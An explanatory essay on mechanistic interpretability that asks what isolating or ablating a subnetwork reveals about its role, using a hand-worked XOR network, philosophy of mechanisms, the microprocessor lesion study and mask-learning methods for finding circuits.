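# Can part of a neural network be isolated to show what it does in the whole?

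## What is a subnetwork, and what does it mean to isolate one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers on examples until the outputs are good enough. Programmers design the training, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network recognises a face or continues a sentence, and they almost never know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to work them out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as reverse engineering, in which a researcher breaks the network into simpler parts, guesses what each part does, and tests the guess.

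Researchers often test part of a network by isolating it, which means neutralising everything else and seeing what the part can still do. In the companion experiment, they remove the part and leave everything else running. Both experiments are easy to run on a computer, but it is less clear what either one shows about the part's contribution to the intact network, even when the network has only two hidden units.

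### The network as a graph

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. In the standard definition, given by Jurafsky and Martin (2024) in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called the weight of that connection, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

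A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with each input. A researcher can therefore intervene on the network either by deleting weights or by overwriting activations while it runs.

Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer. In a feedforward network, each layer passes its activations to the next and nothing flows back, so the network can be drawn as a graph without loops, with a dot for each unit and an arrow for each weight. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because, as the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains, the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what any earlier layer should do. Training determines what those earlier layers do, which is why investigators have something to find out.

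Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Transformers alternate between two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's list to another's. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is an ordinary feedforward network that processes each token's list separately.

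Both kinds of layer add their output to the list rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it computes its output from the current total, and "writes to" the stream when it adds that output in. An early component can therefore influence a much later one directly, without its effect passing through the layers between them. Because each contribution is one term in a sum, a researcher can also delete or swap that term without changing the terms already there. But every later component will then compute from the altered total, so the change spreads to their outputs.

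A network can also be drawn as a graph, at any level of detail. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five fairly small language models, with two to four billion parameters each. These models have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if each node is an attention head or a whole MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each node is a single MLP neuron.

### Subnetwork, circuit, mechanism

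*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), which presents a software toolkit for analyzing subnetworks, defines a subnetwork as any subset of a model's weights or neurons. Even a set of weights chosen at random is therefore a subnetwork. A graph with 234 nodes has about 3 × 10^70 subsets of nodes, and nearly all of them are of no interest, so researchers need search methods.

A circuit is a subnetwork claimed to carry out a particular behaviour of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) makes this explicit by including "is alleged to" in its definition. Researchers must also specify the behaviour with a set of inputs and something to measure. In the most studied case, the inputs are sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the measurement is how strongly the language model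 GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word.

Describing a mechanism takes more than listing the members of a circuit. Philosophers of science describe a mechanism as parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the behaviour. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the learned weights implement an algorithm, and different parts of the network implement different steps of it. A list of twenty attention heads may be a correct circuit without specifying what each head does, in what order the heads act, or which outputs each one uses. A part's role is the step it performs for the whole, which may differ from what it computes when run alone.

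### Keeping only the part, removing only the part

Suppose a researcher has a candidate circuit C in a model M. To find out whether C is sufficient for the behaviour, the researcher runs the model with every activation outside C overwritten and checks whether the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues write the output of such a run as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside C,

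where x is the input and ã is the replacement value. The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference and means that the experimenter sets the quantity by hand. To find out whether C is necessary, the researcher overwrites the activations inside C instead, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Almost any large removal does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the loss with what happens when they remove a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

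These two experiments can give different results for the same component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a toy case in which a component takes input from two others, A and B. If it responds only when both are active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If it responds when either is active, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the other covers for it. A researcher who only removes parts one at a time will miss both A and B in the second case, and real transformers do contain redundant parts like these.

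In the preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a twelve-layer model on the plan of GPT-2 and counted each neuron and each channel of an attention head as a separate component. For one prediction, removing a group of thirteen components changed the model's answer. Yet eight components were enough to produce the original token with every other component at that position set to zero, while eight picked at random never did so in 115 predictions. Eight can be enough because the thirteen are necessary only as a group, and the model may not need every one of them. Setting everything else to zero also removes the components that push against the predicted token, and in this model their combined push was about twenty times the net contribution in its favour. The eight therefore probably had less opposition to overcome in isolation than in the working model.

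### What to put in the gap

"Removing" or "overwriting" a part of a network means replacing its output with another value, because later components still need a number to compute with. This is called ablation, and the choice of value matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resample ablation uses the part's activation on another input, drawn at random. A similar method uses the activation on a deliberately altered version of the same input, say with one name changed. Copying an activation from one run into another is also called activation patching.

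These replacements delete different things. Any activation is the sum of its average over some set of inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, points out that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Miller and colleagues count this in favour of mean and resample ablation. If every input is an English sentence of the same form, these methods preserve whatever the part contributes equally to all of them, such as generic grammar, so the experiment isolates what distinguishes one sentence from another. Zero ablation has no such justification, because zero isn't necessarily a neutral value for the components downstream.

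*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument from Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with means, like replacing them with zeros, takes the model too far from activations that could actually occur. A resampled value is one that the part really produces, but it may be incompatible with the context that a different input has set up, a problem that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises for activation patching.

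### A network small enough to check by hand

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it. Two hidden units and an output are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

This solution comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*. Jurafsky and Martin use it too, but they also put a ReLU on the output. Here the output is a plain sum, which makes no difference until parts of the network are ablated. The weights were chosen by hand, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that training would usually not find such neat integers. But the network has so few numbers that every experiment can be run in full.

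| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y, intact | y, h2 set to 0 | y, h2 set to its mean (0.25) | y, h1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | −2 |

Setting h2 to zero makes the output wrong only for the input (1, 1), while setting h2 to its mean makes all four outputs wrong. On the other three inputs, h2 was already zero, so the errors under mean ablation come from the replacement value, 0.25, which h2 never takes. They don't show that h2 matters for every input. In this network, zero is a more realistic replacement than the mean, contrary to what the case for mean ablation might lead one to expect.

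Which ablation does more harm depends on the measure. Mean ablation leaves no correct answers, compared with three under zero ablation, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.75 against 1. A third option is resampling. If the experimenter draws the replacement for h2 evenly from its values on the four inputs, the output on (1, 1) is 2 three times out of four and 0 when the draw returns the original value. The average is 1.5, the same as under mean ablation, but only because the output is a plain sum. With further non-linear layers after h2, the average output under resampling would generally differ from the output under mean ablation.

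Setting h1 to zero isolates h2. The activation of h2 over the four inputs is 0, 0, 0, 1, which is the logical function AND, and the output is the same pattern multiplied by −2. A researcher who ran only this experiment would correctly report that h2 detects AND, but could not tell from the result that the whole network computes XOR.

In the whole network, h2 corrects the count made by h1. The unit h1 counts the ones in the input, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2. This count matches XOR except on (1, 1), where it is 2 and the answer should be 0. h2 is active only on that input, and its connection to the output has weight −2, which cancels the 2 from h1. Seeing this role requires knowing the activation of h1 and the weight on the outgoing connection of h2, neither of which is part of what h2 computes.

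Changing that one weight from −2 to −1 shows this dependence. The outputs become 0, 1, 1, 1, so the network computes OR. The activation of h2 is still 0, 0, 0, 1, but h2 now reduces the count from 2 to 1 instead of to 0.

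## Must a mechanism have a structure that can be disclosed?

It is easy to see how the parts of the XOR network work together because it has only a few weights and a person chose them. A researcher who looks for a circuit in a trained network has to make two assumptions that are easily confused. The first is that the network's behaviour also comes from parts organised in a particular way, and the second is that researchers can find those parts and work out how they fit together.

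A mechanism has a structure almost by definition, since having organised parts is what makes something a mechanism. It does not follow that the people who study a neural network can disclose its structure. The network could be organised in a way that nobody can describe briefly, or that the usual experiments miss.

### What makes something a mechanism

From the 1990s onwards, philosophers called the new mechanists tried to say what biologists do when they explain something by its mechanism. The best-known definition, by Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), is that mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting and a finishing condition (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015). In a nerve cell, the entities include ion channels, and opening is one of their activities. In a transformer,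 an entity might be an attention head, and its activity might be copying a name from one token's list to another's.

Calling a mechanism "organized" means that the arrangement and timing of its parts make a difference, and that together the parts do something none of them does alone. The mass of a heap of sand, by contrast, is the sum of the masses of the grains, however they are arranged.

The new mechanists disagreed about how independent a mechanism's parts have to be. Glennan's 1996 definition came with the requirement that it be possible in principle to remove a part and study its properties elsewhere. If that were part of the meaning of "mechanism", the parts of every mechanism could in principle be isolated. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the requirement is too strong for some biochemical mechanisms, which have parts that exist only briefly. Glennan and others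 have since settled on a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition does not require the parts to be separable, so a neural network could be a mechanism even if none of its parts did anything intelligible when run alone.

The minimal definition also makes every mechanism a mechanism for something. The parts of GPT-2 that matter for completing a sentence with the right name may not be the parts that matter for closing a bracket. Robert Cummins made a similar point about functions in 1975. His method, which he called functional analysis, explains a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones, and a part's function is what it contributes to the capacity under analysis. If the question is how blood circulates, the heart's function is to pump. Its thumping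 contributes nothing to circulation, though it would help explain how doctors diagnose patients with a stethoscope. By the same reasoning, a part of a network has no role until someone specifies which behaviour to explain.

### Why expect a system to come apart?

The classic reason for optimism comes from Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its components are stronger than those between them. One can study a component of such a system on its own, at least for a while, with little error.

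Simon thought that evolved systems would tend to be made of fairly self-contained pieces, and he argued for this with a parable about two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds watches out of stable subassemblies, so when he is interrupted he loses only the piece he is working on. The other builds each watch as a single whole, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The first watchmaker finishes far more watches, and evolution should favour organisms built from subassemblies for similar reasons.

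This argument probably does not carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts all the weights at once instead of assembling finished pieces. The network has all its parts from the first step, even though it is still useless, so there is no half-built stage that an interruption could destroy. Trained networks may still turn out to be nearly decomposable, but for some other reason.

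In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson described two strategies scientists use to search for mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part of the system. Both are rules of thumb. Localisation fails when a mechanism's components are spread through the system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists sometimes have to give it up. A failed localisation therefore doesn't show that there was no mechanism.

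### Craver's test for what belongs

Most systems contain parts that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, so an investigator needs some way to tell which ones belong to its mechanism. Carl Craver's proposal, mutual manipulability, is the one that philosophers have discussed most. Let S be the system and ψ its behaviour, and let x be a part and φ its activity. According to Craver, x's φ-ing is a component of the mechanism for S's ψ-ing if

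1. x is spatially inside S;
2. some ideal intervention on x's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
3. some ideal intervention on S's ψ-ing changes x's φ-ing.

An ideal intervention affects the outcome only through the thing it targets. Condition 3 sounds odd because it is not obvious how to intervene on the behaviour of a whole. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, takes the condition to mean giving the system the inputs that produce the behaviour and checking whether the part responds.

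On that reading, interpretability researchers already run both experiments. They ablate an attention head and see whether the model's output changes, which tests condition 2. They also feed the model sentences that call for the behaviour and see whether the head's activation changes, which tests condition 3. Every weight is inside the network, so condition 1 doesn't help identify which ones belong to the mechanism.

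Philosophers have found several problems with mutual manipulability. One that matters for networks is that it is only a sufficient condition for a part to belong to a mechanism. Craver discussed parts that fail the test and still seem to belong. An attention head with a working backup is a plausible example.

The other problem is that a part is not separate from the whole that contains it. Making a model complete a sentence necessarily makes its heads do whatever they do when it completes sentences. Intervening on the whole is therefore already intervening on the part, so condition 3 can't be testing whether one causes the other. For this reason, many philosophers now treat Craver's conditions as a guide to the evidence and look elsewhere for what makes a part a component. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) propose that a component is something that lies causally between the system's input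 and its output. This fits networks, but taken alone it would exclude very little, because almost every unit in a trained network lies on some path from input to output.

### The argument for isolating parts

With these ideas in place, the reasoning behind the isolation of subnetworks looks something like this:

1. Organised causal interactions inside the network produce its behaviour.
2. Those interactions divide into parts with distinguishable contributions.
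3. Interventions on the network can reveal those contributions.
4. So isolating a part can show its role.

It is hard to see how the first premise could be false, but the other two face serious objections. The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone.

### Every weight is visible, so what is left to disclose?

Each activation in a network is the result of arithmetic on earlier activations, so something inside the network produces the output. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, considers an objection to this. Strict mechanists want a complete account of the physical parts, but a neural network is a mathematical specification that usually runs as matrix operations on a general-purpose chip, where no physical object corresponds to a given neuron. Rabiza replies that a network can be treated as a "mechanism sketch", Piccinini and Craver's term for a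 functional description that leaves out some structural detail. That seems good enough here, because ablating a head changes a number in the calculation, and the output changes in the same way whatever chip runs it.

But a premise this easy to grant can't tell us very much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a strange situation. Researchers know every weight in the network, can compute its output for any input, can change any number at any point in the run, and can repeat the experiment exactly. No biologist has had this kind of access to a living thing, yet researchers mostly cannot say how a large network does what it does.

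Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the gap with three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why its strategy suits that problem. The algorithmic level covers the steps the system takes and how it represents the things it works on. The implementation level covers how something physical carries out those steps. For a neural network, the implementation level consists of the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them. We know essentially everything about that level, but we don't know the algorithm.

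So what remains undisclosed is how to group the numbers we already have and what each group computes, rather than a quantity we have yet to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this to compression. On this view, understanding a set of observations means having an explanation that is shorter than the observations and that could be used to reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

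Some networks may have no short description. A network trained on randomised data can memorise its examples, but they contain no pattern from which it could generalise. The shortest description of its answers might then be about as long as a list of them. The network would still be a mechanism with interacting parts, but there would be little to disclose beyond its weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit their hopes to networks that generalise. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand the algorithms that such networks learn. They call this a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if it is false. It seems right to call it a conjecture, since it does not follow from the definition of a mechanism or, in any obvious way, from the mathematics of training.

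### Too few joints, or too many?

The premise that the interactions divide into distinguishable contributions could fail if the network is too integrated. It holds when the output is simply the sum of the parts. Suppose that three parts have the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 9. Setting one part at a time to zero lowers the output by 2, 3 and 4 respectively. These drops add up to the output, so it makes sense to talk about each part's share.

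Now suppose that the output is the product, 24. Setting any one of the parts to zero lowers the output by 24, so each part appears to be responsible for all of it, and the three drops add up to 72. We understand how multiplication works, but there is no longer a good answer to how much of the 24 is due to the second part.

Transformers involve both cases. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from different components, but later components compute non-linear functions of it, which mix those contributions together.

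Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, respond to the worry that neural networks cannot be decomposed at all. They concede that the simpler operations behind a behaviour may not correspond to individual neurons or layers, and that the relevant parts may be spread across many of them. They think that decomposability comes in degrees, and that only a serious attempt to decompose a given network can show how decomposable it is. This seems right, but it means that researchers cannot assume that all networks can be decomposed and have to establish it for each one.

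Franklin-Hall objects that a system can be divided in too many ways, and that the new mechanists have no standard for choosing between them. Her example is a nerve cell, which releases neurotransmitter at one end when exposed to neurotransmitter at the other. In the textbook explanation, the neurotransmitter binds to receptors and opens channels in the membrane. Sodium rushes in, opening more channels further along, and the disturbance travels down the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.

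We could divide the cell crosswise into four quarters and say that the neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the state of the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitter. This is a terrible explanation, even though all of it is true and it connects the input to the output through organised parts that affect one another. Franklin-Hall asks what rule the mechanists have that would exclude it.

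She tests a quarter-neuron against Craver's conditions for a genuine part. Scientists should be able to detect a part with independent instruments, and they can measure a quarter-neuron's properties in several ways. They should be able to use a part to change something else, and they can use a quarter-neuron this way. A part should also exist under normal conditions and not just in a contrived experiment, as a quarter-neuron does.

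Finally, a genuine part should have a stable cluster of properties. If a little stability is enough, quarter-neurons count as parts. If only the most stable parts count, the best explanation of the nerve cell will come from fundamental physics, which the mechanists don't want. Franklin-Hall tries a compromise on their behalf, requiring a part's relevant properties to be stable wherever the behaviour of the whole is stable. Quarter-neurons still count, because a quarter of a neuron transmits the signal in nearly all the conditions in which the neuron does.

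Mutual manipulability also fails to rule out quarter-neurons as parts, since interfering with a quarter-neuron changes what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what the quarter does. Franklin-Hall compares insisting on the parts that scientists actually use to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

If we cut a twelve-layer transformer into four blocks of three layers, each block is the equivalent of a quarter-neuron. Ablating a block changes the output, and changing the input sentence changes what the block computes. By Craver's conditions, each block is therefore a component of the mechanism for nearly everything the model does. Passing these tests is evidence that a subnetwork makes a difference to the behaviour, but not that the researcher has cut the network in a sensible place.

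We could prefer the textbook account of the nerve cell to the quarter-neuron account because it supports more predictions, such as what a drug that blocks sodium channels will do. But without some limit, a preference for more predictions would lead us to describe the cell atom by atom, which Franklin-Hall counts as another kind of mistake. In a neural network, the same preference leads back to the complete list of weights.

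### Is there one true decomposition?

One possible answer is that a network has natural divisions of its own, and a good decomposition finds them. Many interpretability researchers write as if this were so. Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving neural networks at their joints, and Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe a search for "ground truth network features".

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, quote both and reject the assumption behind them, which they call the One True Decomposition. They point out that biologists do not need it. The firing of a neuron is a simple activity to someone who studies a brain circuit, but to someone who studies the neuron it is a behaviour with its own mechanism, involving ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, and neither description is more real. Williams and colleagues think the same is true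 of networks, and that the best decomposition depends on whether one wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Philosophers call this position explanatory pluralism.

The dispute affects how researchers interpret their results. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The experimenter chooses the total number of features, and when there are more, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. If there is a single correct set of features, this splitting is a sign that the method hasn't found it. A pluralist might find it no more worrying than having two maps of the same city at different scales. Rabiza treats the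 number of features as a setting for how finely one views the model, and describes work at Anthropic that broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree. They hold that each network has an idealised explanation in terms of its learned internal structure, which they call its ur-explanation, and they argue that this explanation is unique. They define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate activations that an explanation predicts match the model's actual activations, layer by layer, on a chosen range of inputs. This is more demanding than the usual sense of faithfulness, which compares only outputs, because two explanations could predict the same outputs but different activations at every intermediate layer.

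The pluralists have the stronger argument about levels. An account in terms of attention heads and an account in terms of single neurons can both be true of the same model. But pluralism can't reconcile accounts that contradict each other. If two accounts differ on whether a head's output depends on an earlier head, at most one of them is right, even if both are useful.

Layer-by-layer matching could expose the false account, but it can't identify the best of the true ones. A transcript of the model's arithmetic would match every activation without explaining anything, so an account must also compress the computation. How good a compressed description is depends partly on what people want to do with it, as Williams and colleagues say. Whether the available experiments can distinguish rival accounts is a separate problem.

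### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

The premise that interventions can reveal what the parts contribute is hard to check on a brain or a language model, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of a chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of all 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games, and Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

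In one experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Neuroscientists call this a lesion study, and it is the same idea as ablation. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the games, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385, or 11 per cent of the total, were each necessary for one or two of the games but not for the rest.

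No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. The transistors make up simple devices, such as circuits that add binary digits, and a game fails to start if the lesion breaks a device the game needs. Jonas and Kording call the apparent finding that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors "grossly misleading".

Engineers know that the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and that the decoded signals switch on other units, such as the one that does arithmetic or the registers that hold intermediate values. The lesion results show none of this. Having the complete wiring diagram didn't help much either. An earlier analysis had sorted the chip's transistors into several types by their connections, although physically there is only one.

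This is strong evidence that complete access and a large number of interventions are not enough. But the study doesn't show that the chip's structure is beyond discovery. Jonas and Kording partly blame the choice of behaviour, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also specify in their summary that the methods fall short "when used naïvely".

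Circuit researchers avoid some of these problems. They usually study a much narrower behaviour than starting a game, and they measure partial effects as well as complete failures. They can also ablate components in groups, whereas Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time.

In another respect, though, the chip was the easier case, because engineers designed it in modules and there was certainly a hierarchy to find. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that we don't know whether a hierarchical structure can summarise brains as it can the chip. Nobody designed the internal organisation of a trained network either.

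### From intervention to isolation

If all three premises hold for a network, then some set of interventions will reveal what its parts contribute. But isolating the parts is only one kind of intervention, and it may not be the one that reveals this.

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by combining decomposition and localisation with recomposition, which means rebuilding the system from what they have learned about its parts. Their main example of this approach is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's group found a circuit that detects curves. It spans five early layers, includes about 50,000 parameters, and does not appear in the network's design.

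The group first generated, for each neuron, an image that would activate it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines and those that respond to curves. They then followed the weights backwards from the curve detectors to see which earlier neurons fed into them. From this they proposed an algorithm in which simple edge filters combine into rough lines, rough lines into lines and early curves, and those into curves.

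A rival explanation was that the neurons had learned to recognise particular curved objects rather than curves in general. The researchers tested this with artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour and whether or not they were filled in. Finally, they wrote the proposed algorithm into a blank network by setting its weights by hand. This network and the original responded very similarly to the same images.

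Kästner and Crook regard this last step as a severe test, one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Rabiza, who uses the same study as a model for explaining neural networks, also concludes that the decomposition was accurate. The rebuilt circuit is better evidence than an ablation would have been, because a researcher can ablate a group of neurons without knowing how they work. To rebuild the circuit, Olah's group had to specify what each family of neurons does and how the families connect.

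It is less clear how far the success will generalise. Kästner and Crook explain that the design of convolutional networks like InceptionV1 suits the way images are built up from simpler shapes. The early layers of such a network are also a good place to look for tidy parts. In addition, the matching responses are evidence only of what the circuit computes, and finding out what InceptionV1 does with the curves it detects requires experiments on the rest of the network as well.

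## How is a subnetwork found and cut out?

Olah's group found the curve circuit in InceptionV1 by hand, which takes a lot of skilled work and needs a recognisable neuron as a starting point. To find a circuit for some behaviour of a language model, researchers usually use a search program. The program takes the inputs and the measurement that specify the behaviour, and returns a subnetwork.

Two main kinds of program search for subnetworks. One kind, called mask learning, attaches an on/off switch to every weight or neuron and uses gradient descent to decide which switches to leave on. The other kind replaces the information that flows along each connection and keeps the connections where the replacement changes the output. Neither kind tries every possible subnetwork, so either can miss the right one. Mask learning can also produce a subnetwork that does something the whole network never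 does.

### Learning a mask over frozen weights

A mask m has one entry for each weight, with 1 meaning keep and 0 meaning delete. The trained weights w stay frozen, and the search looks for the mask that minimises

L(f(x; w ⊙ m), y) + λ · (number of ones in m).

Here f is the network, x an input, y the desired output and L the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own mask entry. The number λ sets the penalty for keeping a weight. If λ is zero, the search can keep unnecessary weights without penalty. If it is too high, the search deletes weights that the behaviour depends on.

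Gradient descent cannot minimise this directly. It has to know how the loss responds to a slight change in each entry, and an entry that must be 0 or 1 cannot change slightly. The usual way round this is to learn a probability of keeping each weight. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, store a number l for each weight, set at first so that the program keeps the weight with probability 0.9. The program then repeats the first four of these steps many times:

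1. For each weight, draw two random numbers U1 and U2 between 0 and 1, and compute s = σ(l − log(log U1 / log U2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the weight if s is above 0.5 and delete it otherwise. The chance of keeping it works out at exactly σ(l).
3. Run the masked network on examples of the target task, and add to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of all the l's.
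4. Compute the gradient as if the network had used s instead of the rounded value, and adjust the l's accordingly.
5. At the end, keep every weight for which σ(l) is above 0.5.

The method in step 4 is called the straight-through estimator. It is approximate because the gradient is computed for a slightly different network from the one that ran. Rounding matters because fractional mask entries could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

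To choose the penalty, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the network's whole task. They raise the penalty until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it until the masked network performs well enough, for example at more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy. If the penalty is too low, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and two subnetworks can seem to share more than they do.

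In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) use masks to test whether BERT, a language model from 2018, learned grammar from its general training. They look for a subnetwork of BERT that can do a task such as identifying parts of speech, and train only the mask and an output layer. The standard test, called probing, trains a small extra network to do the task from BERT's activations, but that network might learn the task by itself.

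Their switches follow a hard concrete distribution. The program draws a random value between 0 and 1, much as before, then stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1 and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A switch can therefore be exactly on or off, while the values in between still have a slope that gradient descent can use. The penalty is the expected share of switches that are not at zero. It stays off for the first quarter of training and rises steadily over the next half.

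The toolkit from Lepori and colleagues includes hard concrete masks and continuous sparsification, which uses no random draws and gradually hardens a soft mask into an on/off one. Their baseline deletes the smallest weights. The toolkit can attach switches to weights or to whole neurons.

### One operation, two subnetworks

Csordás and colleagues used masks to test whether networks reuse their parts. In one experiment, they trained a network to take four numbers a, b, c and d and return a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. A network that reused its parts would learn addition once and use it for both sums. They trained one mask for each sum and also tested each mask's inverse, which deletes only the weights that the mask keeps.

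In a feedforward network, the mask for the first sum gave 100 per cent accuracy on that sum and 1 per cent on the second, the level of guessing. The inverted mask gave 20 per cent on the first sum and 94 per cent on the second. So the network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. The two subnetworks compute the same function when run alone, but have different roles because each produces a different output.

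Csordás and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they trained a network to add or multiply the same two numbers, with an extra input specifying which operation to perform. The two operations shared many weights, especially in the first and last layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Deleting the addition weights cut accuracy on multiplication to 69 per cent, and deleting the multiplication weights cut accuracy on addition to 20 per cent. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

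To test whether the method can detect shared weights, a control experiment copied the input and output weights for one sum in the double-addition network to the other. This made the two sums indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers, as they should.

### Did the search find the function or build it?

A network can contain a subnetwork for a function that the intact network never computes. Suppose we delete just one of the XOR network's six weights, the one from x2 to h1. Then h1 equals x1, h2 still detects AND, and the output y = h1 − 2·h2 is 0, 0, 1 and −1 on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If we count anything above one half as a yes, this subnetwork computes "x1 but not x2". Nothing in the intact network computes that function, but a mask search for it would still succeed with a perfect score, and the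 researcher might report an "x1 but not x2" circuit.

In larger networks, a search can find a working subnetwork even when the weights are random. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to untrained networks. Without a mask, such a network gets about 10 per cent of handwritten digits right, the same as guessing. The best mask made by a simple rule kept weights that became large in a separate training run without changing sign, and it raised accuracy to 80 per cent. When the researchers also replaced every remaining weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86 per cent.

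They then trained masks by gradient descent over untrained weights. With the remaining weights scaled up to compensate for the deleted ones, the best mask reached 98.0 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for ordinary training of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, the best mask reached 76.5 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for ordinary training.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their algorithm scores every weight and keeps the top-scoring share in each layer. It updates the scores of deleted weights too, so those weights can return. From a random network with 69 million weights, it selected 20.6 million that classified 73.3 per cent of the images correctly, matching ResNet-34, a standard network with 21.8 million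 trained weights. The random weights within each layer differed only in sign. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, accuracy was about 68 per cent.

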